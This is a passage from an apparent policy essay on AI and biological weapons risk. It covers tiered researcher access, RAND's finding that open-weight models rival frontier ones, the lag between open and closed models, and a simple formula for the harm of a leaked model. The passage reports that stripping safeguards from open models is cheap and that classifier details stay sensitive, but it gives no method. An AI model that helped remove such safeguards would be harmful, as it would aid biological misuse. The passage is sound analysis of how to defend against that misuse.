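Tiers also cost money and can exclude people unfairly. Hosts pay for computing, software and staff to judge applications. Carter and Butchello warn that common signs of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions over newer ones, particularly in the Global South. They suggest flexible criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted a person to decide instead of an automated check. Human review would be fairer to unusual applicants, but slower.

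### The open models that already exist

These precautions may seem pointless if an attacker can download a capable model and remove its safeguards. RAND, an American research organisation, tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, according to Steph Guerra, who led the study. In an October 2026 interview, she called removing the safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost" and within reach of many capable actors. She did not name the models or give a price, so the interview supports the general finding better than any exact comparison.

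If that is right, restricting research on the models RAND tested would protect very little. Attackers would still have their copies, and researchers would be less able to learn how the safeguards fail. The finding also weakens the case for guarding a closed model that is no more capable in biology than the open ones, because an insider who misused its helpful-only version would gain little that was not already available.

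But the argument does not apply to more capable models. Guerra told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that most of the dangerous thresholds for AI in biology had not yet been crossed. A new model could cross one, so the existence of weaker open models does not justify publishing it or handling a helpful-only version carelessly.

Developers rarely measure how much a new open model adds to risk. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation standards, and most met none. One later attempt, the *Beam Model Technical Report*, compares Beam with 12 other open models and rates Beam's effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited".

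A comparison like this can miss the gradual build-up that Özcan et al. and Wallace et al. warn about. Also comparing every model with the same older model would show the total increase.

RAND (2026) treats model safeguards as one part of a strategy that combines nine measures, including safeguards for open models, managed access, checks on people who buy biological materials, and monitoring for misuse. Guerra points out that an attacker would still have to obtain materials, then make, test and release the agent. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not slow a sophisticated state programme. Secure research access therefore matters most against attackers who could not build or steal a strong model themselves, who are also the most likely to use a free one.

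### How far open models lag behind

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models differ, partly because they measure different things. The AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months for cyber tasks, while the Singapore Consensus gives several months overall. An older estimate from Özcan and colleagues is a performance gap of about 15%, which does not convert directly into time. According to CBS News, Moonshot says its Kimi K3 still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but consistently outperforms some frontier closed models in certain categories. In biology, OpenAI's August 2025 test found almost no gap. Four to seven months is a reasonable working figure, but the true lag for hazardous biology could be shorter or longer.

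The lag affects how much harm a leak from a closed model could add. Suppose open models improve at a steady rate g and lag L months behind, and someone leaks a closed model a months after its release. If the added danger is proportional to how far the leaked model is ahead, its total until open models catch up is

D = g(L − a)²/2

for a smaller than L. With a lag of six months, a leak on the day of release gives D = 18g. After three months it gives 4.5g, a quarter as much. Real progress is uneven, and a model that crosses an important threshold may be dangerous for as long as it stays ahead, however small its lead. The formula still gives a reason to treat older models differently from new ones.

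A developer could use this when deciding who gets helpful-only versions and copies of weights. The newest model might be available only to government institutions under close supervision. Once open models matched it on biology tests, the developer could let university researchers fine-tune it or place a copy with a custodian. The decision should depend on those tests and not just on the model's age, because open models may lag by a different amount in biology than in coding or general knowledge.

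The lag also affects decisions to publish new weights. Releasing a model at the level of existing open ones changes little, but releasing one that matches the closed frontier could give attackers its abilities several months early. A short lag reduces the potential harm of releasing a frontier model, provided that other developers would soon have published a similar one anyway.

It has much less effect on what researchers may publish or reveal. A hazardous laboratory protocol remains hazardous even if another model could also write it. Details of a classifier can also stay sensitive after the model it was protecting is out of date, since the developer may be using the same classifier to protect its newest model.
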